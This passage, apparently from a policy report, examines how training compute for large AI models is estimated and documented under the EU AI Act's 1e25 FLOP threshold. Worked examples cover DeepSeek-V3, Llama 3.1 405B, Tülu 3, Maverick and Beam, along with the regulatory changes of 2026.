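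The guidelines also misstate the condition for using 6ND. A footnote allows the rule for dense models with significantly more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. The paper the guidelines cite, by Kaplan and colleagues, uses the model's width in this comparison, not its parameter count. As printed, the condition would exclude almost no models, since a twelfth of an 8,192-token context is 683.

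Erben and colleagues had recommended a stricter procedure, with providers reporting both estimates and regulators using their geometric mean. Across 23 models with enough public data, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This is roughly the size of the 30% margin, so a provider could do both calculations honestly and find that only one was accurate enough.

Erben and colleagues also suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten between the estimates as evidence of non-compliance. This threshold would miss a lot of hidden training and could flag honest work. R1-Zero, for example, would fail if an inspector assumed normal pretraining speed. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a provider's own figures can't detect fraud, and that direct verification would need access to the hardware.

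### The documentation form

The AI Act requires providers to document the compute, training time and energy used for each general-purpose model, though some open-source models are exempt. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a voluntary tool for meeting the Act's obligations. The Code includes a documentation form with fields for the amount of computation, the method used to estimate it, and the training time in both calendar days and hardware days. Multiplying hardware days by 24 gives GPU-hours, so a completed form contains both figures needed to reconcile GPU-hours with compute.

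However, the form accepts hardware days rounded to one significant figure. Llama 3.1 405B took 1.285 million H100-days, which would round to 1 million. Rounding would raise the implied MFU from 35% to 44%, which is higher than the best rate Meta reported, and an inspector might suspect an error where there was none.

The form would still be an improvement on most public documentation. Islam and Zaman counted a predecessor's disclosures toward a release only if the developer explicitly said they still applied, and developers often didn't say so. But providers give the completed form to regulators on request and don't have to publish it, so outsiders won't necessarily learn more.

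### The case study of auxiliary models

To test their definition, Erben and colleagues applied it to Tülu 3 405B, a model that Ai2 made by giving Llama 3.1 405B further training. One stage teaches the model to prefer better answers:

1. Several models, including the one in training, answer a set of prompts.
2. GPT-4o scores the answers, and the developers pair better ones with worse ones.
3. A frozen copy of the model calculates how likely it would have been to write each answer.
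4. Training makes the better answers more likely, relative to the frozen copy.

Erben and colleagues exclude the first two steps because another developer could reuse the answers and scores. They count the third, because its results are useful only for this model, and the fourth, because it updates the parameters. Together these two steps take 8 FLOP per parameter per token. For about 150 million tokens,

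8 × 150e6 × 405e9 ≈ 5e20 FLOP

The additional training stage used about 1/80,000 of the original model's training compute, yet the average benchmark score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. This is a weakness of any compute threshold, because a stage that adds almost nothing to the total can still change what a model can do.

The Commission's rule on synthetic data treats the first step differently. The compute used to generate the answers counts unless the resulting data is public. Ai2 publishes its data, so it could leave this compute out, but a company that did the same work and kept the data private would have to include it. Erben and colleagues wanted to avoid such distinctions, partly because nobody can reliably tell which model produced a public dataset. But they note that the AI Act itself lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include.

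The study also shows how an outside estimate can end up in policy advice. It reports that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute for post-training. DeepSeek disclosed later that year that post-training took 5% of the GPU-hours, and its share of the FLOP was even lower.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B under the EU definition

| Item | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts: pretraining, with attention | 3.85e24 | 4.06e25–4.14e25 |
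| Counts: long-context training | 1.05e23 | up to 1.9e24, if not already included |
| Counts: post-training | about 7e21 | about 3.5e23 for fine-tuning |
| Counts: generating private synthetic data | not published | not published |
| Excluded: training other models | the R1-series teacher | the code model, about 2.4e24 |
| Excluded: experiments | not published | not published |
| Total without synthetic data | about 4.0e24 | 4.1e25–4.4e25 |

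The 4.06e25 figure for the Llama model is Erben and colleagues' own detailed count. They also estimated the compute for its fine-tuning, based on a guess about the batch size. The other figures come from earlier calculations, which convert V3's post-training hours to compute using its pretraining speed.

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is 40% of the 1e25 FLOP threshold, and a 30% error wouldn't bring it close. Including the missing compute for generating synthetic data is very unlikely to change this. If the model that generated the data had as many active parameters as V3, it would have had to produce about 82 trillion tokens for the total to reach the threshold, more than five times V3's pretraining dataset.

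R1's total compute includes V3-Base's because DeepSeek trained R1 from V3-Base's weights. Even if all 147,000 of R1's additional GPU-hours had run at the H800's FP8 peak, they would have added only 1.0e24 FLOP, bringing the total to about half the threshold.

Excluding experiments matters more. If Nathan Lambert's guess about V3's experiments is right and they ran as efficiently as the main run, including them would bring the total to between 1.2e25 and 1.9e25 FLOP, over the threshold. A provider could also mistakenly conclude that V3 exceeds the threshold by using its total parameters in the guidelines' 6ND formula, which is meant for dense models. This gives 6.0e25 FLOP.

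Llama 3.1 405B is at about four times the threshold, regardless of which optional items are counted. Generating synthetic data probably adds little to its total too. If Meta had the 405B write 30 answers of 1,000 tokens for each of 25 million training examples, that would take about 6e23 FLOP, under 2% of the declared total. Even with that included, the model would remain well below California's threshold.

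Neither company has to comply with the EU rules for these models until 2 August 2027, because both models were on the market before 2 August 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b three days after that date, so it had no grace period.

### Models whose position depends on the definition

Maverick's own training took only 2.2e24 FLOP, and the guidelines exclude the training of its teacher, Behemoth. They don't specifically address the teacher's forward passes. Running those passes on all 22 trillion of Maverick's tokens would take 1.3e25 FLOP, which alone exceeds the threshold.

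Meta could reasonably exclude from Maverick's training compute the passes that were also part of Behemoth's training. The extra passes are harder to exclude, because their only purpose was to improve Maverick. If they covered more than about 61% of Maverick's training tokens, its training compute would exceed 1e25 FLOP. The real share is probably much smaller.

It is harder to tell whether Beam passed 1e25 FLOP. Its pretraining took about 3.4e24 FLOP, including attention, and Reflection then used roughly 7 million GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. The EU definition counts reinforcement learning, including the generation of answers. If the chips used for reinforcement learning had the same peak speed as those used for pretraining, Beam would pass 1e25 FLOP at an average utilization of about 12% during this stage. That is at least twice R1-Zero's probable utilization, but within the wider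 of Denain and Wu's ranges for reinforcement learning. Reflection could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the number of tokens its model generated and trained on.

### Changes in 2026

Governments and experts have pressed the Commission to change the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and gave energy reporting a lower one. The lower priority for energy reporting could make checking harder, because Erben and colleagues suggest using energy consumption as another way to estimate GPU-hours.

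Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass 1e25 FLOP. According to the law firm Cobalt, amendments to the AI Act took effect in July and postponed some of its deadlines. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

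Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 1e26 FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced models. Llama 3.1 405B would then fall below it, as would GPT-4 on Epoch AI's estimate, while Grok 3 would stay above. The EU and California would have the same threshold, but a model near it could still be above it under one set of rules and below it under the other, because the EU explicitly counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data and SB 53 doesn't mention it.
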